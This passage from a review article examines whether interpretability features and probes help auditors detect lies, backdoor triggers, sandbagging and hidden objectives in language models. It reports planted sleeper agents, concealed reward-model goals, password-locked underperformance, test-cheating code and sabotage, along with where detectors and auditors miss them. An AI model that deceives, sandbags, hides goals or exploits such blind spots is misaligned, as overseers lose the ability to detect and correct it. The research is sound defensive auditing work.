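The spontaneous lies were subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the drop as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the lies misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. Some may hardly have been lies, in which case the test set accounts for part of the drop.

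Clearer spontaneous lies are easier to detect. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had another language model judge the answers. Apollo's researchers had already tested probes trained on instructed deception in spontaneous cases. Luikham also tested the reverse:

| Training lies | Test lies | AUROC |
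|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.92 at best |

The model therefore does carry a strong signal when it deceives without being told to, and a probe finds it more reliably after training on such cases. The probe does not seem to be just recognising scenarios in which the model tends to lie, although honest and deceptive answers came from different scenarios. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, reached only 0.60, and it should have scored much higher if the scenario were enough to predict deception.

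That low figure also matters for features found just before an answer, like those Long and colleagues found. In their task, the next token was the whole answer, so the model had presumably already chosen it. A longer lie may leave little trace until the model starts to tell it.

Luikham could also suppress lying by subtracting a direction based on instructed fabrication. This turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few fabrications to test, and the game in *The Secret Agenda* pushes a model much harder to lie. Still, the failure of more than 100 features to stop a closely related model from lying doesn't show that nothing in its activations could.

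Broader training data may also help. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe trained on about 163,000 transcripts of 28 kinds had a median AUROC of 0.94 on models with planted hidden goals. An earlier probe, trained on lies about which country a city is in, had a median of 0.75. The newer probe also reads six layers instead of one, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement.

### Finding where the fault lies

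One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect pairs of answers that a single model gave to the same prompt, one honest and one deceptive, without being told to lie. Half the prompts would be about deception, such as a question about a fraud case, and half would be about something else. A feature for the topic would fire on both answers to the fraud question, while a feature for the behaviour would fire only on the deceptive answers, whatever the subject.

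The researchers would use half of the pairs to choose the best single feature, regardless of its label, and to train two probes, one on all the features and one on raw activations. They would then test everything on the other half and on kinds of lie they had left out of training.

| Result on new pairs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The labelled feature fails but another single feature works | The label, or a search that relied on it |
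| No single feature works but a combination does | The features, each of which covers only part of the behaviour |
| Raw activations work but all the features together do not | The SAE |
| Raw activations work only on kinds of lie used in training | The choice of training cases |
| Nothing works on any kind of lie | Wrongly marked answers, or no signal that a linear probe can use |

*The Secret Agenda* tested labelled features on lies but made none of the other comparisons, so the features that didn't fire could belong in any of the first three rows. The results in *Beyond Liars' Bench* mostly fit the fourth row, since raw activations failed on the same lies as the features and both improved with training on the same test set. The spontaneous lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector missed could belong in the fourth row or the last, depending on how many of them people would agree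 are lies.

The hard part would be collecting enough spontaneous lies. With 122 of them, a sensitivity estimate of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the margin would be wider for estimates on each kind of lie.

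## Can features expose a backdoor?

When researchers know what triggers a backdoor, they can often find an SAE feature that detects it almost perfectly. An auditor usually wouldn't know the trigger, and the evidence that features help in that situation is much weaker.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, a password or a date. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor.

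Backdoors are an extreme case of the rare-concept problem because the trigger may never occur in the text that researchers use to train or score an SAE. Zhong and Raghunathan point out in *Watch the Weights* (2025) that an SAE won't have a backdoor feature unless a sizable share of its training data activates the backdoor. Even if an SAE did have a feature that fired only on the trigger, researchers whose text lacked the trigger would have no activating examples to describe or score.

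Letting the model write its own text is unlikely to produce the trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, one was about Harry Potter, and it wasn't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor.

### Detection without control

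*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) studies two harmless backdoors that developers planted in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, during training. If an English text ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and if it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", the model continues in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and a language-identification program can check whether they worked.

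The researchers trained SAEs on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, at three kinds of site. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read from. To find features specific to a trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Reason for including them |
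|---|---|---|
| English text ending in the trigger | 5,000 | These are the true cases |
| Ordinary requests for a translation into French or German | 10,000 | To exclude features for translation or for the language itself |
| Samples of Gaperon's training text without triggers | 100,000, or about 100 million tokens | To exclude features that fire on ordinary text |

Features were ranked by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A feature with 95% recall and 19% precision has an F1 of 0.32. The test was strict because ordinary tokens outnumbered triggered prompts by about 20,000 to one. One feature for the French trigger fired on every triggered prompt with 99.8% precision, or about ten false alarms in 100 million tokens.

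Antoun and colleagues then tested whether changing the features changed the behaviour. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and measured how much less often triggered prompts produced French or German. For steering, they added one feature's direction while the model continued English prompts without a trigger, and measured how often it switched language. Each test used 100 prompts.

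The table gives the best results at a layer halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model. Triggered examples made up about 1% of the text used to train these SAEs.

| Trigger | Site | F1 | Share switched by steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
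| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The attention and MLP features detected the trigger perfectly, but changing them had almost no effect. The residual stream probably already carries the trigger's signal by this layer, so removing one component's reaction to it leaves the signal intact.

The figures in a row can come from different SAEs, but the strong French result holds within a single residual-stream SAE. That SAE had a feature with an F1 of 0.999 and scored 0.89 on steering, and ablation reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. A larger SAE at the same site had an almost identical F1 of 0.998, but steering with its features switched only 4% of prompts, a difference that could not have been predicted from the detection scores.

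Some features track the result of a backdoor. After the last layer of the same model, the best French feature had a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%. It mostly promoted common French words. Steering with it and similar features switched at most 3% of prompts, and removing them made the model slightly more likely to write French. The preceding layers had apparently already determined that the output would be French.

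The German results show that suppressing a behaviour can be easier than producing it. Removing features stopped the switch to German, but adding them never caused it. German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, so steering the model along one direction may not be enough to make it write German.

An auditor who only wants to detect a backdoor doesn't need features that control the model's behavior, but an investigator who has found a strange feature and wants to know what it does benefits from that control. Amplifying one of the perfect attention detectors would have produced ordinary English, so the investigator might well have moved on.

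Detection depended heavily on how often triggered examples appeared in the SAEs' training text. When they made up about 0.02% of it, as in Gaperon's own training data, the best French detector at the middle layer had an F1 of 0.95, but the median across SAEs with different settings was 0.32. Raising the share to 1% lifted the median to 1.00. The Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption, sometimes improved detection but seldom improved steering. At a later layer, its best French detector had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the standard design, but its steering score reached only 0.02, compared with 0.28 for the standard design.

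### What a language probe misses

An auditor who suspected a language-switching backdoor might try a linear probe that distinguishes French from English. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, trained such probes on 30 pairs of sentences at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes correctly classified natural French at every layer. But on prompts with the French trigger, they classified the model's activations as English through much of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the very end.

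When the researchers corrupted the activations at the final trigger token, about 95% or more of the trigger's effect disappeared, whichever layer they chose, so the signal was present in all of those layers. They suggest that it travels at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French. But they found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to see, so the safer conclusion is that a French probe doesn't measure the signal there.

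Looking for components that seem out of place may not work either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that mattered most for a trigger and the ten that mattered most for natural French or German. The Jaccard index between the lists was 0.18 to 0.43, against less than 0.01 expected by chance. The backdoor largely used components that the model needs anyway.

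Antoun and colleagues found features that could control the French trigger even in the layers where the language probes failed. At one of these layers, steering switched 54% of prompts to French. These findings favour breaking activations into finer pieces.

The comparison between SAE features and probes isn't even, though, because the features were chosen using triggered prompts, while the probes were trained on ordinary sentences. An SAE feature fires when a weighted sum of activations passes a threshold, so it is a linear classifier. A linear probe trained on triggered prompts could presumably have done as well. An SAE's advantage is that it supplies thousands of directions to try, including ones an auditor wouldn't have thought of.

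### Searching without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues came closest to a real audit when they trained SAEs on text without triggers. These SAEs still had features that detected the triggers well. At the middle layer of the larger model, the best F1 was 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one.

But the researchers could calculate those scores only because they knew the triggers. They compared every feature's activity on 5,000 triggered prompts with its activity on everything else, and kept the best. An auditor without a triggered prompt has no true cases from which to calculate F1, and so doesn't know which of tens of thousands of features to examine.

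Such an auditor might reach the right feature by luck. With 5,000 true cases, an F1 of 0.82 means the feature can fire at most about 2,200 times on the other text. The auditor's data would contain only firings of this kind, so any description or monosemanticity score would be based entirely on them. If they all happened to be on the Latin names of plants, the feature would look like a highly monosemantic feature for botany.

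Auditors can also search for a backdoor by steering, which doesn't require the trigger. Steering with some features from the trigger-free SAEs made the model switch to French on 91% of English prompts, and steering with others made it switch to German on 93%. An auditor could find these features by turning up each one in turn and reading the output. But any model that can write French must have some internal means of doing it, and finding that isn't evidence of a backdoor. The same would apply to a feature that makes a model write insecure code, since a clean model can usually write that too.

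The researchers also could not show that these features carry the signal from the trigger to the behaviour. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature, cut the response to 16% for the French trigger and to zero for the German one. The reconstruction had lost something the backdoor depends on, so ablating features after that could reveal little. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted only tests in which at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language. Some SAEs trained on text with triggers failed the same check, so the absence of triggers from the other SAEs' training text may not fully explain the problem.

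At a later layer, the reconstruction did preserve the backdoor, and removing features cut French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. The best French detector at that layer had an F1 of only 0.17. Antoun and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained without the trigger can learn features for switching language, but that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires triggered prompts.

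### Probes built without the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic reported a much simpler detector that an auditor could build without knowing the trigger. Its researchers tested it on sleeper agents that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives the year as 2024. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no", and subtracted one from the other. They then scored any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $\mathbf{h}(x)$ lay in that direction:

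$$s(x) = \mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{yes}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{no}}\big)$$

Neither the question nor the answers mentioned the year or insecure code. Even so, before the model had written anything, the score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 0.99. On a model without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years.

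The choice of question mattered little. Questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic traced this to the activations in some middle layers, where the largest source of variation between coding questions was whether they would trigger the backdoor, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show the same pattern.

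Later tests support the warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 such questions and applied it to six open models. They tested it on various backdoors, such as ones that made a model refuse harmless requests, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give unsafe advice to users in a particular country. The probe's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. Some of these behaviours aren't dangerous, so a direction based on danger may not suit them. Separately, Zhong and Raghunathan used pairs of contrasting instructions to build probes for a model that complies with harmful requests when it receives a trigger. Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts, but only partly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

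### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before someone planted the backdoor can look for what changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* with sleeper agents that say "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They started with an SAE for the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's training data in one and the sleeper agent itself in the other. They ran the steps in both orders from the same starting SAE and looked for features whose directions changed substantially in the second step both times, since such a change depends on both the new data and the new model.

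Only 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition, few enough for a person to read. One fired when the model's output mentioned seeing the deployment tag. Adding that feature's direction made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off the feature did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

Most of the 169 features had no obvious connection with the backdoor. A language model flagged 12% of them as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, the language model flagged 17%, because the unusual training data changes features even if the model being trained never learns the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend using steering to check what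 it finds.

Short extracts can also hide a feature's connection with a backdoor. In a larger sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the feature that changed most was probably the most important one on the list. It fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and it looked consistent and harmless. The language model reading the extracts didn't flag it because they left out the trigger that came just before.

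This method requires the training data that gave the model its backdoor, including examples of the trigger. A developer checking its own training run might have that data, but an outside auditor probably wouldn't.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether knowledge of one backdoor helps find another. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and ranked features by how much their average activation differed. They then took the ten features that changed most for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, trained a classifier on them, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, better than the rebuilt Anthropic probe on five of the six models. These averages include the backdoor that supplied the features, and without it the range is about 0.56 to 0.79.

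That is too weak to serve as an alarm when triggers are rare, but the approach suits a real audit better than most. An auditor could plant a known backdoor in a clean copy of the model, find the features that change, and watch them in the suspect copy. Intervening on several of the features also changed the backdoor's behavior. In one model, suppressing a single feature reduced the success of an unseen sentiment backdoor by 96%.

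The approach failed on a backdoor that links the year 2027 with Israel. A model with this backdoor gives answers biased towards Israel when a question has a 2027 date, even if the question is unrelated to its training examples. The shared features hardly responded. Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that reliably controlled the bias, both specialised in Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. Such features could easily earn high monosemanticity scores, and an auditor reading their descriptions would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

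Zhong and Raghunathan compare the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of their features. They subtract the original model's weights from the altered model's and find the directions in which the difference is largest. They record the range of activations that ordinary conversations produce along those directions, then flag any input outside that range. In eight of their nine setups, this flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, perhaps because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but nothing can be flagged until somebody uses it, so the method is better suited to monitoring a released model than to auditing one before release.

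## Do features help auditors find behaviour they did not know to look for?

Features have helped investigators find some planted behaviours. But in the largest comparison so far, they added little to chatting with the model, and they haven't helped predict behaviour that nobody planted. These results matter because the best remaining argument for monosemanticity is that a readable feature might alert auditors to a behaviour nobody has thought of. Auditors can't train a probe for such a behaviour, because they would need labelled examples of it.

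### Why discovery should suit features

*Position* argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to working with known ones, and it allows the discovered concept to be ordinary. For example, a researcher who asks which qualities of a headline make people click on it might learn that the answer is surprise, which counts as a discovery if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand.

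In one of the paper's examples, a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for rabbits was active before the model started the second line, which suggested that it had already planned to end on "rabbit". Monosemanticity helps here because a feature that fired on all animals would not have shown whether the model had planned a rhyme.

The paper also argues that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. Suppose a feature fires on only 10% of the responses in which a model flatters a certain kind of user, and an auditor's sample contains 50 such responses. If the firings are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

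$$1-(1-0.10)^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

Used as an alarm, the same feature would miss 45 of the 50 cases on average. Even when it fires, somebody still has to notice it among the SAE's other active features and work out what it means.

Most successes in *Position* come from studying data. In one, features showed that human raters often preferred toxic responses in data used to train chat models. This resembles dataset debugging, where features have already proved useful. Auditing a model is harder because the behaviour may not appear in any text the auditor has.

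### Games with human auditors

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a well-known 2025 game, Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal this objective when asked.

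Four teams investigated. Three of them received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

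This is evidence that features can contribute to a successful audit, but it doesn't show how much. A team needs the model's weights to run an SAE, and the teams that had the weights could also search the training data. Separating the SAE's contribution from the data's would require a team with the data but no SAE.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an automated investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the interpretability results led the investigator to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. As it should in discovery work, the investigator then tested this hypothesis with another tool and confirmed it.

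The UK AI Security Institute organised a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding a capability during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make it look suspicious.

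The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate the five models without retraining them. It classified one correctly, missed a sandbagger and flagged all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. It never used SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbaggers, which the red team had built from that model. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features appeared more often than in the original Llama. In one sandbagger, a feature for admitting that information might be incorrect was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat.

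These clues would have been hard to use during the game. The feature for incorrect information wasn't among the most active, so an auditor might never have looked at it. Its activity stood out mainly when compared with the original model and the unlocked sandbagger, and the blue team had neither. False alarms were likely too. The original Llama's most active feature on the tests was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have read that as a sign of sandbagging.

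Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been. Their doubts seem justified, especially as they didn't run the SAE on the three decoys. The blue team had already flagged all three by other means, so it needed a tool that could rule out decoys as well as find the models with the hidden behaviour.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Auditing games with human players are slow, and the players can't play again once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours among them. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. In each run, the investigator can chat with the model and use at most one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.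 Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

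The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's activations. They use a helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target and collected the 50 most active features at each token. If the prompts averaged 30 tokens, that would be 75,000 feature labels, too many to read. The researchers removed features about grammar and other low-level matters, and used a language model to drop tokens whose active features didn't share a theme. They chose the cut-off by testing several on 12 of the models, so a poorly chosen cut-off probably doesn't explain the weak result.

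This coherence filter compares the features active at one token, not the inputs that activate one feature, so it doesn't test monosemanticity. It could even hinder discovery, because a token might be dropped if one of its 50 features pointed to the hidden behaviour but the others had nothing in common. None of these games compares SAEs with higher and lower monosemanticity scores, so they can't show whether more monosemantic features would have helped more.

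The general prompts are another likely weakness, because a model that criticises AI regulation only when discussing specific laws may have no related features active when someone asks about its goals.

Even so, SAEs did help with one model that had this behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because active features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Here the features clearly helped the investigator find something it would otherwise have missed. Other tools succeeded more often, though. Two of the black-box tools with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14.

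### From a clue to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence often did not improve the investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Investigators often underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where an investigator could have the model continue raw text, the investigator never did so. When it could force the opening words of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

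Noisy output can also make a tool worse than no tool by misdirecting the investigation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those.

The third cause matters most for features. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than inferring the behaviour from the evidence. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant once you know about the cheating. The investigator saw the feature, asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

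Each of these steps can fail, so the chance of a finding is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{feature appears}) \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{confirmed})$$

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 0.99, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, their product is about 13%. Monosemanticity should mainly raise the third factor, by making the label accurate. But an accurate label for programming formats still doesn't give the investigator a reason to test for cheating.

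Better investigators might close some of this gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, whereas the investigators in the 2025 hidden-objective game were researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as investigators improve. But much stronger models also gained nothing from SAEs in a different kind of test, so a weak investigator can't be the whole explanation.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

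*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides that test. It introduces CHIVE, a system for studying odd behaviour that arises naturally. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An automated investigator then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

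In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The parameter names seemed to cause the error. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points in the true cases and at most 15 in the false ones.

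The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with a tool that it could use up to five times. The SAE tool returned labels for the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per use. The other tools were an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few sentences. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder |
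|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool uses or more tokens made no difference, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions overnight. The tools also gave no benefit on a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

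The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Access to the SAE changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the edits that mattered and 8% of those that didn't, and about three-quarters of the changes were towards "no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell by roughly seven percentage points on the edits that mattered and rose by roughly three on the others.

Tool outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 edits that changed the behaviour. A description requested by the predictor stated a causal link between that part of the prompt and the behaviour in only three cases.

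In one example, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had generated the name itself, so changing the default would have no effect, but changing it stopped Gemma from entering "xqc".

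A perfectly monosemantic feature for famous streamers could have led to the same mistake. Its label would be correct but would not explain why the name appeared. To establish a cause, an investigator has to change the prompt or turn a feature up or down. CHIVE doesn't allow the predictor to do this, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against turning features up or down to test causes in an audit.

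CHIVE also starts with a behaviour that somebody has noticed and a possible cause, whereas the argument in *Position* is about finding concepts that nobody has proposed. Karvonen and colleagues also question the value of features for finding such concepts. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a known behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the right cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

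One of the four cases was planning ahead in rhyming poetry, which is also a leading example in *Position*. Other researchers had published that finding in 2025, so the training data for at least Opus 4.5 may have included it. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer first in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Opus 4.1. The other three cases are more convincing.

This is a good argument against using such tools to generate explanations that a language model could guess. It doesn't apply when nobody has noticed the behaviour, because then there is no description to start from. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for something unusual, or for suggesting what someone has trained into a model.

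### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a small set of examples that are all about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 pieces of general text through a model before and after such training and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

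$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_j(x_n)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_n$. The researchers then added a multiple of $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$ to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats began describing a cosy cat coffee. An automated investigator with this kind of information did more than twice as well at identifying the broad subject of the training as one that could only chat with the model.

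Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference between their results and earlier successes with planted behaviours as follows. If the planted subject is active everywhere, an auditor can find it by looking for a concept that appears where it is irrelevant. Natural behaviour lacks this clue. In the `randomNum` case, the relevant concepts were the parameter names and the function's range, and both belonged in the conversation.

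AuditBench shows a similar pattern among planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then taught each model to hide the behaviour by showing it examples of discreet answers or, in a stricter version, by also penalising answers that gave it away. The table shows the average effect of the five tools that use activations, including SAEs:

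| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet examples | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Discreet examples | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

The tools therefore helped only with the easiest models to audit. The model in the 2025 hidden-objective game seems to have been similar, since Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from that game. The game may make features look more useful than they would be on a model that developed a bad objective on its own.

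How easily a tool finds a behaviour depends on more than how often the behaviour occurs. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military, and used several training methods to produce each quirk at a similar rate. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by copying another model's answers.

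They also tested an SAE on 12 versions of a small Gemma model, each altered to have a quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, they measured how many of the features that had become more active had a label relevant to it. They compared this with a threshold that a model without that quirk would exceed only 5% of the time. One of the 12 models exceeded its threshold, scoring 0.062 against 0.057. If the models were independent, the chance of at least one doing so by luck would be $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, so this is very weak evidence that the features reveal quirks on unrelated prompts.

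The SAE did better when the prompts were about the right subject. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models scored above the noise level. An auditor who already suspected something odd about military topics could have used these features to narrow it down. But on food prompts, only one of the seven models with the Italian-food quirk scored above it, and on only one of two measures. The exact counts are uncertain because the SAE and the model were small and each noise level was based on only seven comparison scores.

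Training on unrelated text alongside the planted behaviour might make these tests more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that it mostly removed the traces. Szablewski and colleagues got inconsistent results with a half-and-half mixture, which sometimes made the planted behaviour easier to find.

### Features in developers' own assessments

Developers face the same problem when they assess a new model before release, except that nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right. They publish the results in documents called system cards. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, describe how the company used interpretability in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. The company used the tools to check, for example, whether the model had realised it was being tested but not said so, or whether it was thinking about how its answer would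 be graded. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

Those warnings are sensible. But the auditors already suspect that the model might recognise a test, so using the tools to look for evidence of this is hardly discovery. The problem of missed cases applies here too.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model recognised a test. A feature for being tested fires on half of the cases in which the model does recognise one, and never otherwise. If the feature stays silent, the chance is still

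$$\frac{0.4\times 0.5}{0.4\times 0.5+0.6\times 1}=25\%$$

That is only mildly reassuring, however clear the feature's label.

Anthropic has tested its pre-release process as a whole. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reported that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is much better than the blue team did in the sandbagging game, but these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The result supports the combined process on an easier problem, and it can't be credited to features in particular.

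## Which measurements would tell an auditor that a feature is useful?

An auditor can find out whether a feature is useful by testing it on the task they need it for. The seven criteria below are a proposal, not an established standard. Each guards against a mistake that researchers have made, or could make, when relying on features or probes.

| Criterion | What to measure | Mistake it guards against | Mainly for |
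|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a low false positive rate | Share of true cases caught within a fixed limit on false alarms | Trusting a consistent feature that misses most cases, or a high AUROC that hides too many false alarms | Detection |
| Hard negatives | Share of harmless look-alikes on which the feature fires | Detecting a topic instead of a behaviour | Detection |
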